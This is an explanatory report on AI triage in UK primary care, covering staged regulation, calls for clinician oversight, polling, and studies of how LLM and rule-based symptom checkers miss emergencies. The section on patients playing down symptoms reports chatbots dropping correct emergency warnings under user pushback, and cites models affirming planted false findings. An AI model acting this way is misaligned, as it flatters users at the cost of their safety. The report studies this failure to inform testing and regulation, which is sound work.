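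In *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, the Commission's chair, the eye doctor Alastair Denniston, puts patient safety at the heart of the framework but observes that people do not try to live in "absolute safety" in normal life. He has also said that any innovation must "earn its place". Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who chaired the Commission's technology group, told the MHRA that generative AI can behave differently depending on the circumstances and change after its launch, so a single approval cannot settle whether it is safe. That changes the significance of the delay Topol concedes, because if a company replaces its model every few months, even an excellent trial before launch may have tested a version that patients no longer use, and supervision has to continue anyway.

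The Commission wrote its proposal for medical AI in general. In triage, the first stage might have the software interview patients and record a disposition that nobody acts on, while staff route everyone as usual. The team then compares the software's dispositions with the staff's. In the second stage, the software advises a narrow group directly, perhaps adults under 40 with a sore throat, and a clinician reads every case within the hour. If the software misses few emergencies, clinicians read only a sample of cases, and the team adds more symptoms and older patients. Before each stage, the team writes down how many missed emergencies would return the software to the previous stage.

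People who want proof first would accept the opening stage, because the software cannot affect anyone's care at that stage. The disagreement begins when patients act on its advice. The Commission would allow that in a restricted setting to find out how the software performs, whereas Sivanathan and colleagues would first require the software to pass tests with validated simulated patients.

The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations in October 2026. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) lists "exploring" staged authorisation among the government's commitments, so the stages and the tests for passing them do not exist yet. The plan also needs people to supervise the AI. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a think tank that carried out research for the Commission, said "the real test"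 would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

### Software asks, a clinician routes

Many doctors would accept an AI interviewer but not an AI that decides where the patient goes. In its evidence to the Commission, the Royal College of General Practitioners calls for AI systems to be "decision-supporters, not decision-makers" (RCGP (2026)). It wants AI recommendations clearly labelled, records showing that a clinician reviewed them, and doctors free to reject them. The College was writing about AI across general practice. Applied to triage, its rule would let the software question Alex, summarise his answers and suggest an urgency, but a clinician would read the summary and choose between A&E and next week's test.

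One reason is that medical decisions depend on more than the facts a form collects. GPs interpret guidelines in light of a patient's preferences and circumstances. The RCGP complains that AI outputs sound more certain than they should, and that their fluent prose makes errors easier to accept. Another reason is that a patient harmed by bad advice should be able to find a person who was responsible for it, and the RCGP wants responsibility for care to remain with the clinician. Some members of the Commission that proposed L-plates may also never want AI to work unsupervised. Its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, told the MHRA that patients want AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians".

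The College wants external validation and prospective trials before widespread use wherever patient outcomes are at stake, even if a clinician reviews the tool's output. It argues that a clinician can reasonably rely on a tool only if its makers disclose how often it fails. It also argues that makers who launch a tool without adequate validation should share responsibility for any resulting harm with the healthcare organisation.

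Supporters of human control also recognise that it could become a formality. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that a person can remain "nominally responsible" for a decision the system has in practice already made. A GP with 80 summaries to approve before lunch, nearly all of them sensible, may stop checking for errors.

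Review also takes clinicians' time, about 200,000 hours for the 6.1 million clinical submissions of July 2026, assuming two minutes each. Practices already spend much of that time reading online forms, and a good summary could reduce it. But a health service that hopes software will reduce its clinicians' workload has a reason to want the software to route some patients without clinician review.

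### What the public says it would accept

Every camp can find support in the polls. The most direct evidence on My NHS GP comes from a Health Foundation survey of 8,000 UK adults and 2,027 NHS staff. Pulse's *NHS App 'GP in your pocket' function could face patient resistance* reports that 49% of respondents would use the tool for non-urgent care and 32% would not. In households where the main earner was unemployed or in casual work, the figures were 35% and 36%. If those answers predict behaviour, a tool meant to widen access would help worse-off people least.

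Seven in ten respondents preferred a human to check AI's outputs even if that made results slower, which favours the RCGP's position. 72% wanted strong evidence requirements even if they delayed new tools, which favours proof first. The poll ran from 30 July to 1 October 2025, according to DJS Research's *UK adults back new NHS app features but remain cautious on AI* (2026). The government had announced the tool only weeks earlier, so people were responding to a brief description of something they had never used.

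The Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos later held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The MHRA reports that, with more time to discuss the subject, participants made accuracy their top priority and human oversight an essential condition. They also wanted regulation to be proportionate to risk and no group to receive worse care because of AI.

People's behaviour is harder to interpret. Ipsos' *Half of the public avoided seeking help from their GP* reports that 55% of respondents to the December 2025 poll said they preferred to contact their practice online to make an appointment, but filling in a form for a receptionist is very different from letting software decide. The 15% who have asked a chatbot instead of the NHS went further and accepted advice that no clinician had checked. They may trust the chatbot, or they may have been unable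 to get an appointment.

### The facts in dispute

Evidence can settle much of this disagreement where it isn't about values, but it cannot settle how many unnecessary trips to A&E are acceptable to prevent one death, for example.

The case for proof first is stronger if AI interviews miss emergencies because of a weakness in how LLMs gather information, which would affect every product built on them, than if the cause is a gap in one product's questions, which its team can fill. NHS England's case depends on how often symptom checkers and nurses misjudge urgency now, because no one can show that AI triage is "no worse" until someone has measured the present service. Everyone needs to know whether chatbots' test results predict what happens when worried people use them at home, and how many patients a study must follow to show that misses are rare. If that number is very large, neither a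 small pilot nor the early stages of an L-plate scheme can provide the proof.

The RCGP's position depends on whether clinicians who review the software's advice catch its mistakes, as does the L-plate scheme while the software is learning. The scheme also depends on what regulators can require before launch, and on whether anyone would notice a missed emergency after launch in time to withdraw the software.

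## How an AI interview can miss an emergency

An AI interview can go wrong at any step between the patient's first message and the trip to hospital. Researchers have found some faults in nearly every language model they tested and others in only some models. The shared faults strengthen the case for requiring evidence of safety before software triages patients. Most of the evidence on faults comes from simulated patients, so it is much more useful for understanding how AI interviews miss emergencies than for estimating how often they do.

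### The fact that never comes up

Sivanathan and colleagues give the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. It began suddenly as she lifted a suitcase, peaked within seconds and was the worst of her life. Those details suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill, but she doesn't mention them and the tool doesn't ask. The tool reads what she wrote correctly, but without the details that would have sent her to A&E, it suggests a tension headache or migraine and assigns her to routine follow-up.

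*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026), a study from Imperial College London, tested how models handle histories as thin as hers. Auger and Scott generated 1,000 conversations between a doctor and patients with 33 kinds of headache and facial pain. The fullest covered 40 clinical features, and the thinnest covered a fifth of those. They gave the transcripts to GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, and to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

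With a full history, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses 97.5% of the time. Auger and Scott also asked it whether each patient needed a brain scan or a lumbar puncture (a needle in the lower back to sample spinal fluid), and let it answer that it was too early to decide. It gave that answer for 5.2% of these decisions when the history was complete and for only 13.8% when four-fifths of the history was missing. Its list averaged about five diagnoses in both cases.

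Triage worsened more. The models had to choose between A&E, review within 48 hours, a routine appointment and self-care, and Auger and Scott counted the last two as unsafe for an emergency. GPT-5.2 made an unsafe choice in 7.0% of emergencies when given full histories and in 42.9% when given the least complete ones. For GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%.

Judging by these percentages, there were only about 42 emergencies at each level of detail, so the true figure behind the 42.9% could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 57%. The models also read finished transcripts and could not ask questions, and no doctors did the same task for comparison. Even so, a cautious reader of a history with little detail could have chosen review within 48 hours, which would have counted as safe.

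In *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026), eleven LLMs each interviewed simulated patients based on real emergency department records. After ten questions, the models had drawn out 58% to 68% of what the patients could have told them. Size and price made little difference. GPT-5.6 reached 66%, Claude Fable 5 reached 64%, and a small medical model reached 68%. Many of the missing facts were items on long medication lists, which may not have affected urgency. But in the conversations Zhu and colleagues generated to build the test, ten rounds still missed 14% of the facts they had marked as important for triage.

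Some tests cannot detect this failure because they treat any symptom missing from the record as absent. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluated emergency triage tools for patients, using simulated patients who denied every symptom that the hospital notes did not mention. They answered "no" 78% of the time, and the researchers could not tell how many of those answers were real denials. Anyone reviewing a safety case should therefore ask how the simulated patients answered questions about symptoms the record did not mention.

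Rule-based symptom checkers miss facts for a simpler reason: nobody wrote the question. eConsult's calf-pain form, for example, did not ask about recent childbirth. Once someone notices such a gap, adding a question fixes it. Tools that adapt their questions are harder to check. In *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) described the same panic attack to Ada Health, once for a man and once for a woman. The tool recorded details of chest pain for the woman and only tense chest muscles for the man. The difference did not change the leading diagnosis, but a tester who had tried only one of the two patients would not have known that the interview could take another path.

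### Red flags that arrive late

Asking the right question doesn't help if the answer doesn't affect the urgency rating. Suppose Alex opens with his cough and mentions his swollen calf six messages later. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on conversations of this kind between emergency nurses and patients, stopping each one at five points to ask the model for an urgency level from 1 to 5.

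The models chose a triage level based on the opening exchange about the main complaint and barely moved from it. Deleting later parts of the conversation hardly changed the results. Yet the models had picked up what the patients said. When asked to list red flags from the later turns, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 in each of the most urgent simulated cases. In the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as more evidence arrived.

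Three clinicians read 50 of the same conversations and usually waited longer than the models before deciding. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement with the correct level and 1 means perfect agreement, each clinician scored at least 0.887, and the best model scored 0.295. Neither extended reasoning nor asking the models to plan first raised the plateau.

This comes closest to being a general fault of LLMs, since all six models shared it and it also appeared in 50 conversations that clinicians wrote. But the size of the gap is uncertain. The clinicians' scores look high compared with real practice. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to American emergency departments, in which the assigned level was wrong in 32% of cases. Simulated patients may be easier for clinicians to assess. Newer models may also do better. Claude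 Fable 5 scored 0.517 when Zhu and colleagues gave it completed conversations, although these were mostly different cases.

### Talked out of an emergency

Patients often play down their symptoms. They may be frightened, unable to pay for care or reluctant to lose a day's work. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested how three WhatsApp health chatbots responded to understated symptoms. The chatbots support people with hearing problems in South Africa, women with diabetes in Kenya and patients with lung disease in India. None is a general triage service, but a user of any of them could have an emergency.

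In one test, a simulated mother wrote that her child, who had an ear infection, now had a bad headache and found light painful, which can mean meningitis. It was late, and she suggested going to the clinic in the morning. The chatbot agreed. In another conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, then said she thought babies sleep a lot, and the chatbot replied that this "can be normal". Mittal and colleagues saw both a medical model and general ones recognise an emergency at first, then withdraw the warning although the user had offered no new clinical information.

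The researchers told the simulated users to push back, because such users are otherwise unrealistically cooperative. The tests therefore show that the failure can happen, but not how often real patients would cause it. Some of the study's authors work for the company behind the simulator, which benefits when its tests find faults. Others work for the organisations that run the chatbots, which do not benefit from such findings.

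Sivanathan and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user is upset. They also cite tests in which models elaborated on an invented laboratory result, sign or diagnosis that researchers had planted in the prompt in 50% to 82% of cases. If a doctor saw the patient before the rash appeared, a relative's report that "the doctor said it was only a virus" might mislead the software in the same way.

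### The likeliest explanation

In an example from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a patient who takes metoprolol for heart disease has recently had some chest tightness. The patient also sleeps badly and feels more anxious when worrying about their parents. A model replied that the symptoms were "very consistent with anxiety". It mentioned the heart disease and advised emergency care if certain further symptoms appeared. Clinicians judged this a mistake, because new chest tightness in someone with known heart disease needed urgent advice immediately.

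Anxiety may well have been the most likely cause, but even a small chance of a heart attack justifies going to A&E, as with Alex's possible clot. The conditional advice also leaves the patient to decide whether the emergency has begun.

A model can make this error even when it identifies the dangerous condition. Auger and Scott found cases where models listed subarachnoid haemorrhage as a possibility but still advised against the lumbar puncture that could have confirmed it. A test that gives credit for naming the right diagnosis would count those answers as successes. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a benchmark of medical advice across specialties, where 77% of errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed.

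### "Today" instead of "now"

Software can also recognise that a patient is seriously ill and still choose too slow a response. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on statistics from 19 Nigerian health centres. For each patient, the models had to choose between treatment at the centre, referral to hospital that day and immediate referral. One hundred of the patients had emergencies such as meningitis, sepsis or severe malaria.

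| Model | Emergencies referred now | Emergencies referred today | Non-urgent patients correctly kept at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 of 100 | 77 of 100 | 38 of 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 of 100 | 0 | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 21 of 40 |

An earlier version of the benchmark counted an emergency as safely handled unless the model kept the patient at the health centre. All three models score 100% by that measure. But a delay of several hours can kill a patient with meningitis who would otherwise have recovered. On a stricter measure, which accepts only the answer "now", the smallest model scores 23%.

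The smallest model can look like the best choice because it made the fewest unnecessary referrals. Gabriel and Olawuyi assigned a penalty to each type of error and compared the models' totals. When they set a high penalty for unnecessary referrals, to represent a region whose hospitals are nearly full, the smallest model ranked first even though it had downgraded 77 emergencies. A buyer who saw only the final ranking would not know about those emergencies.

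The test used tidy cases that already included temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level, so it provides little evidence about interviewing. Both authors work for a company that provides AI triage, and some of their labels for the models' failures contradict their own definitions, though the counts in the table don't depend on those labels. The two larger models never made this error, so it isn't universal. But developers still have a reason to use small models, because they cost less to run. Auger and Scott also found GPT-5-mini less safe than GPT-5.2.

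Auger and Scott's own scoring was lenient in a similar way. They counted review within 48 hours as safe for meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage, both of which need immediate hospital care. A stricter rule would probably have raised the rates of unsafe triage they reported.

### Why confidence may not give a warning

One safeguard is to have the software pass a case to a clinician whenever its confidence is low. This works only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having models read a completed conversation and give a probability for each of the five urgency levels. They then looked at severe misses, where a model chose one of the two least urgent levels for a patient the hospital had placed in one of the two most urgent.

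Most of the models with enough severe misses to compare were, on average, at least as confident in those misses as in their correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe misses, so a confidence threshold might catch some of them, but average confidence isn't enough to determine how many.

The headache case suggests why a model's confidence can mislead. The model calculates its confidence from what the patient has said, and a mild account of a day-old headache fits a tension headache very well, even with the detail about the suitcase missing. If the software refers every case in which its confidence is below 80%, it might book this woman a routine appointment with 90% confidence, while referring a patient who gives a long, contradictory account of a minor complaint.

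A safety case needs separate evidence for a rule of this kind. The team should count the severe misses that stay above the threshold and repeat the count for each new model, since Zhu and colleagues found that models differ. Sivanathan and colleagues suggest measuring a different kind of confidence, which is how sure the software can be that it has ruled out the dangerous explanations. For the woman with the headache, that confidence should be low until someone asks how quickly the pain began.

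### What the patient does with the advice

Even when the software directs a patient to the right care, the patient may not get there in time. They may read "urgent" as "this week", decide the warning doesn't apply to them, or have nobody to look after their children.

Some of these failures begin with how the software words its advice. Zhu and colleagues asked each model to explain its decision to the patient and compared the explanation with a list of key points. GPT-5.6 included 56% of the points and Claude Fable 5 only 39%, although Fable 5 was better at choosing the urgency level. A company that selects a model for its triage accuracy could therefore end up with one that explains its decisions poorly. In a randomised trial led from Oxford, chatbots often named the right condition during the conversation, but users' final decisions did not always reflect it.

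The patients who played down their symptoms to the WhatsApp chatbots had practical reasons that better wording would not remove. Someone who cannot afford to miss a shift may understand the advice perfectly and still go to work. The software could ask whether the patient can go for care now and alert a person if the answer is no. Measuring how often patients ignore a correct warning requires following up real users, because simulated patients do not face these practical constraints.

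### Who is likelier to be missed

Most of these failures put patients at risk when their illness does not follow the usual pattern. For an audit in March 2026, Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered four written cases into Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI, each time for a man and a woman in their forties with the same symptoms. Two of the cases described acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart that includes heart attacks. The symptoms were chest pressure in one case and fatigue, an aching jaw, back pain, nausea and breathlessness in the other.

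With chest pressure, Ada put the chance of a heart attack at 50% for the man and 40% for the woman. Without it, the estimates fell to 6% and 3%, and the leading diagnosis for both patients was hyperventilation. The absence of chest pressure changed the estimates much more than the patient's sex did, but women having heart attacks are more likely than men to have no chest pressure.

The audit's direct comparisons between the sexes gave mixed results. In the case without chest pressure, Docus rated the probability of acute coronary syndrome "high" for the man and "moderate" for the woman. Its advice described immediate medical attention as "crucial" for him and prompt evaluation as "important" for her. Isabel ranked heart attack first for the man and third for the woman when there was chest pressure, but the rankings were reversed without it. Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each case once, always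 entering the man first, and describe their findings as hypothesis-generating. News reports that symptom checkers miss heart attacks in women should not rest on this study alone.

Two other studies suggest worse results for women. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* describes a test in which researchers switched the patient's sex in 50 real notes. GPT-4o, now an old model, was less accurate for women with coronary artery disease. In the headache simulations, Auger and Scott found that GPT-5.2 made unsafe triage choices for 23.5% of women with emergencies and 7.3% of men. That comparison did not adjust for differences in which emergencies the women and men had, so chance may explain part of the gap. A developer can test for such bias cheaply by running the same case many times and changing only the patient's sex.

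Human triage is uneven too. In the American audit that Basu describes, staff under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than White patients. An LLM could reduce such a gap or reproduce it.

The software may also misunderstand what people with limited English say. Mittal and colleagues built simulated patients who mixed Hindi with English, misspelled the names of medicines or knew their tablets only by colour and shape. Some used "jee-ghabrana", which literally means nausea but can also mean feeling generally unwell. Software that records only nausea may ask the wrong questions. Auger and Scott also varied their patients' English, but their published results break down unsafe triage by age and sex but not by language.

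There is even less evidence about digital skills. The clinic study that Sivanathan and colleagues criticise, which excluded emergencies, also required patients to speak English, have one main complaint and use a computer instead of a phone. An 80-year-old with several illnesses who types slowly on an old phone could not have taken part. Field studies of symptom checkers also rarely report results for separate groups, so claims that a service works for everyone usually have little evidence to support them.

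### What reduces the misses

Better questioning can prevent many of these errors. In Auger and Scott's simulations, the doctor followed a fixed script. When the script was complete, GPT-5.2's unsafe triage fell from 42.9% to 7.0%, or about 3 of 43 emergencies. Most of these unsafe decisions therefore came from missing facts that a standard set of questions can collect, though the full script covered 40 features for headache alone.

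Simply telling a model to ask more questions can reduce its diagnostic accuracy, by up to 11.3% in one study cited by Sivanathan and colleagues. They contrast that study with SymptomAI, a randomised study in which a systematic interview gave better results than letting users lead the conversation.

Srirag and colleagues' results suggest separating the interview from the decision. The same models that missed late red flags in conversation matched the correct urgency much better when they received the case as a structured record, with agreement scores between 0.59 and 0.70. The records were more complete and orderly than the conversations, which may explain part of the improvement. A developer could use the LLM to turn the patient's words into answers on a fixed form, then use written rules to check those answers for danger. Alex's form would contain "breathless" and "one calf swollen", and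 a rule would send him to A&E whatever the conversation had been about at the start.

Such a rule could also stop the software from downgrading an emergency because a patient says, "I'm sure it's nothing." It would allow the urgency to fall only when the patient corrects a fact, for example by explaining that both calves have been swollen for years.

It is hard to decide which facts should trigger the rule. Even the least urgent simulated patients had an average of 1.8 red flags that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both identified. A rule triggered by any one of these would send a large share of those patients to A&E, so designers need rules based on combinations, and those rules can miss an emergency if its combination is left out. A heart-attack rule that begins with chest pain would miss the woman with fatigue and an aching jaw. These simulations don't show how well an overriding rule works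 with real patients, so a company that relies on one has to test how many emergencies it catches and how many people it sends to hospital unnecessarily.

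## How often symptom checkers and nurses misjudge urgency

Tests with simulated patients can reveal how an interview goes wrong, but measuring how often it does requires real patients. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies in which real primary care patients used an automated triage tool and researchers collected the results as they went along. The search covered January 2015 to November 2025 and found more than 2,200 records, but only four studies qualified.

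All four studies tested symptom checkers that use fixed rules or decision trees. Alamoudi and colleagues would have accepted studies of machine learning or generative AI, but found none that met their criteria. The evidence from real patients therefore covers only the older technology, and there is little of it.

| Country | Patients scored | Judged against | What counted as under-triage | Under-triage |
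|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 877 at health centres | A nurse who assessed them | Any lower level of urgency | 151 (17.2%) |
| Canada | 581 at emergency departments and family practices | The treating doctor's diagnosis and plan | Advice to stay at home with an urgent problem | 9 (2%) |
| Netherlands | 126 app users | A nurse who phoned them | Advice not to contact a doctor when the nurse would have advised it | 14 (11%) |
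| United States | 16 who went to an emergency department within 48 hours | Their attendance | Any advice short of emergency care | 2 (12.5%) |

The rates can't be ranked because each measures something different. Alamoudi and colleagues combined three of the studies and got an average of 90.8% safe triage, with a margin of error from 31.9% to 99.5%, but they warn against treating that average as a summary.

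They also write that no study reported serious adverse events, but their table of results marks adverse events as "not assessed" in all four. None of the studies compared triage accuracy between patient groups, and the Finnish researchers did not record their patients' age or sex.

### The same 877 patients, counted differently

Omaolo is Finland's national online symptom checker. Liu, Kaila and Koskela (2024), in *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment*, tested it at 18 health centres between 2018 and 2020. Patients filled in one of 15 questionnaires when they arrived. An experienced nurse then assessed them without knowing what Omaolo had recommended. The urgency levels ranged from immediate treatment, through care within 2, 10, 24 or 72 hours, to self-care.

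Omaolo and the nurse chose the same urgency level for 471 patients, or 53.7%. Omaolo chose a higher level for 255 and a lower one for 151. Yet Liu and colleagues report that 97.6% of Omaolo's assessments were safe.

They reached that figure by counting an assessment as potentially unsafe only if the nurse rated the case urgent and Omaolo rated it non-urgent or suitable for self-care. This happened to 21 patients. Omaolo rated another 130 patients as less urgent than the nurse did, but those assessments counted as safe. Some of those differences hardly matter, since a sore knee can usually wait 72 hours as well as 24. But an assessment would also count as safe if Omaolo recommended care within two hours for a patient whom the nurse wanted treated at once.

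Liu and colleagues also report that Omaolo had a sensitivity of 62.6% and a specificity of 69.2%. Its decisions had a correlation of only 0.089 with the nurses', where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. These three figures can't all come from the same division of patients into urgent and non-urgent, because that sensitivity and specificity would produce a clearly stronger correlation. A buyer would need the underlying counts to know which figures to believe.

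A review group examined the 21 potentially unsafe cases and found no sign that Omaolo had endangered anyone. Five of the group's nine members worked on developing Omaolo. The researchers did not follow up with the patients, and acknowledge that they could have used return visits or hospital admissions in the next 30 days as the test instead. They write that the results were "crucial for the continuation" of the service.

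None of the 15 questionnaires covered chest pain, breathlessness or abdominal pain, so the study offers little evidence about the conditions that most worry triage nurses. Someone having a heart attack could have entered the study only under another complaint, such as heartburn (24 people) or shoulder trouble (47). The study's protocol, *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker*, included plans for a separate test with written cases because the team did not expect to see enough rare and acute illness in real life.

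An under-triage rate should also be read alongside the over-triage rate. Liu and colleagues compare Omaolo with Ada, which German researchers had tested on 378 walk-in patients at an emergency department. Ada under-triaged 8.9% of them, about half Omaolo's rate, but over-triaged 57.1%, about twice Omaolo's rate.

### Ten emergencies out of ten

Chan, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, tested their prototype on tablets in the waiting rooms of two Canadian emergency departments and 13 family doctors' practices. Patients answered its questions but did not see its advice. Two of the researchers, one of whom had designed the checker, later classified each patient's urgency from the diagnosis and treatment in the doctor's notes, without seeing the checker's recommendation.

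The checker would have sent all ten patients with emergencies to hospital. One had gone to a family doctor with a possible blood clot in a deep vein, which might also be the cause of Alex's swollen calf. The other nine were already at an emergency department, with problems that included a drill wound through the hand and a bleed that needed a transfusion. Few people with such injuries would use a symptom checker to decide whether to stay at home. Patients who arrived by ambulance bypassed the waiting room, and Chan and colleagues suspect that those who felt very ill ignored the tablet. Ten cases are also too few to rule out that the checker misses one emergency in four.

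The 2% under-triage rate covers nine patients with urgent problems, such as fractures and an abscess, whom the checker would have advised to stay at home. It would have given the same advice to another 23 who needed routine care from a doctor. Including them raises the rate to 5.5%. Chan and colleagues left them out, reasoning that a delay would have done them little harm, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure danger.

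Much of the gap between the Canadian 2% and the Finnish 17.2% comes from this choice. Counting only the 21 potentially unsafe cases would give Omaolo a rate of 2.4%. The two definitions still don't match exactly, but the published rates are not evidence that one checker is eight times as dangerous as the other.

Differing definitions of "safe" can also make Omaolo look better. In the comparison by Alamoudi and colleagues, the Canadian checker's "safe triage rate" in family practice is 85%, which counts only correct advice as safe. Omaolo's 97.6% also counts over-triage and most under-triage. Omaolo gave exactly the right level in 53.7% of cases.

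### Who decides what the right answer was

In a Dutch study, *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application* (Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues, 2018), a triage nurse phoned 126 people who had used an app called "Should I see a doctor?". The nurse agreed with the app in 81% of cases, but thought that 14 of the 43 people (33%) whom the app had told not to call a doctor should call one.

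The app and the nurse followed the same national triage system, so any mistake in that system's rules would have shown up as agreement. The comparison also allowed only two answers, to call a doctor or not. If the app told someone to wait for their own GP on Monday when they needed the out-of-hours clinic that night, its advice still counted as correct.

One source of error was that the user and the nurse sometimes worked from different complaints. The researchers knew which complaint the user had picked in the app for ten of the 14 under-triaged patients, and in six of those ten the nurse had used a different one. One user had picked "skin" for what the nurse recorded as a child with a fever.

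*Rapid Design and Implementation of an Integrated Patient Self-Triage and Self-Scheduling Tool* (Judson, Odisho and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that asked patients in San Francisco about COVID-19 symptoms. Sixteen of the people who completed it went to the emergency department within 48 hours, and the tool had classed 14 of them as emergencies.

Neither of the other two cases was clearly the tool's mistake. A telephone hotline had offered one patient a video appointment, but the patient preferred the emergency department. The other went there after failing to get a clinic appointment. The researchers could find no visit by 92 people whom the tool had classed as emergencies. Some may have gone to another hospital, and others may have ignored good advice. Attendance is therefore only a rough guide to where people needed to go.

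A larger Swiss study falls outside the review because it took place at a hospital. Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024), in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, asked doctors to judge a checker's advice to 2,543 patients. A single doctor read each case and found the advice not urgent enough for 210 patients (8.3%). Two more doctors read those 210 cases, and both agreed about only 50 (2.0% of all patients). Five others then voted on whether the advice in those 50 cases had put the patient's life or health at risk.

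Under the original plan, a case counted as hazardous only if all five doctors thought a risk was likely or rather likely. No case met this standard. The researchers later added a majority rule, under which four cases counted as hazardous. In one of these, four of the five doctors thought a risk was rather likely, but the fifth doctor's disagreement kept the case out of the main result. A company could accurately quote this study as finding an under-triage rate of 8.3% or 2.0%, and a hazard rate of 0.2% or zero.

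A case that satisfied the first doctor went no further, so later rounds could only remove errors from the list. In the first two rounds, the doctors read a summary written by the symptom checker. If it never asked Alex about his legs, its summary wouldn't mention his calf, and the doctor would have no reason to object. Only the last panel saw the hospital's discharge reports. Meer founded and runs the company that makes the checker, although an independent statistician analysed the results and an outside trials unit monitored the study.

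### Cases that telephone triage got wrong

Healthcare providers in Sweden must report serious mistakes to a national inspectorate. Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) turned 69 reports of faulty telephone triage into written cases for *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*. Seven doctors then acted as each patient, using the online symptom checker that most Swedish regions offer. In the 390 trials the researchers kept, the checker's advice was right 356 times, too urgent nine times and not urgent enough 25 times.

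All 25 failures came from four of the 64 cases left in the analysis. Two involved children who were very thirsty or passing a lot of urine, which can be the first sign of diabetes. Under Sweden's triage guidelines, such a child should be seen within a few hours, but the checker's designers had deliberately allowed 24 hours if there were no other warning signs. In the other two cases, the patient needed immediate care, but gaps in the checker's content kept it from asking the necessary questions, and it recommended care too late in 11 of 14 attempts.

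The researchers picked these cases because nurses had triaged them wrongly by telephone, so the nurses' score was zero by design. The checker might fail on other cases that nurses handle well, but the test included none of those. Ilicki and colleagues say that the result should not be applied to the system as a whole.

The test also favored the checker in several ways. The checker's designers had based its rules on the same guidelines that defined the right answers. The researchers left out extremely atypical cases, such as a patient with a headache who turned out to have had a heart attack. If a report didn't say how the symptoms began, the doctors were to assume that they had begun suddenly. That assumption would have helped the woman whose headache started as she lifted a suitcase, because she never said the pain came on suddenly.

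The researchers excluded 58 trials in which doctors left out symptoms or added new ones, even though they had the case in front of them. Patients at home have no case description to follow. Some of the researchers work for Platform24, a Swedish health software company.

### What the older audits found

Before these studies, researchers mostly tested symptom checkers by typing written cases into them. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies of 48 checkers. Half of the studies used real patients or their records. Six studies measured triage, and the checkers' average accuracy in those studies ranged from 48.8% to 90.1%.

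The upper figure isn't comparable with the others. It comes from a test by Gilbert and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues describe it as the share of advice that was safe, a measure that counts overly cautious advice as a success. Without it, the highest average in the review is 66.7%.

In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021) found that symptom checkers gave the right advice 57.7% of the time and safe advice 82.6% of the time. All 141 answers to self-care cases were safe, because there is no less urgent level to choose. A study can therefore raise its safety score by including more self-care cases, such as colds.

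Emergencies are a better test, but audit results differ. In two audits that covered a broad range of illnesses, checkers recognised 80% and 63% of emergencies, and were less accurate on less urgent cases. WebMD, a popular American checker, did worse on emergencies when tested on eye conditions. It gave correct advice for 39% of eye emergencies and 88% of non-urgent eye problems, although the number of cases was small.

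Symptom checkers did not clearly become safer over time. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) reports that a follow-up audit in 2020 found checkers less cautious than in 2015 and missing 40% of emergencies. Developers have since revised many of these products, so the audits are more useful for deciding how to test a checker than for choosing one now.

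### How often people get it wrong

*Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2011) reviewed studies of evening, night and weekend phone lines published between 1989 and 2009. The review's average result depends heavily on who was calling.

| Callers | Share triaged safely |
|---|---|
| All real patients | 97% |
| Real patients with very urgent problems | 89% |
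| Simulated patients with very urgent problems | 46% |

The 97% is high partly because most callers aren't seriously ill, so few can be under-triaged. The gap between 89% and 46% is harder to explain, since both groups had urgent problems. Huibers and colleagues point out that researchers write simulated cases with a clear right answer, which makes a wrong one easy to spot. Experts usually judge real calls afterwards, when many apparent emergencies have proved harmless, and they may accept a range of decisions. The true rate of safe triage for urgent callers could be anywhere between 46% and 89%.

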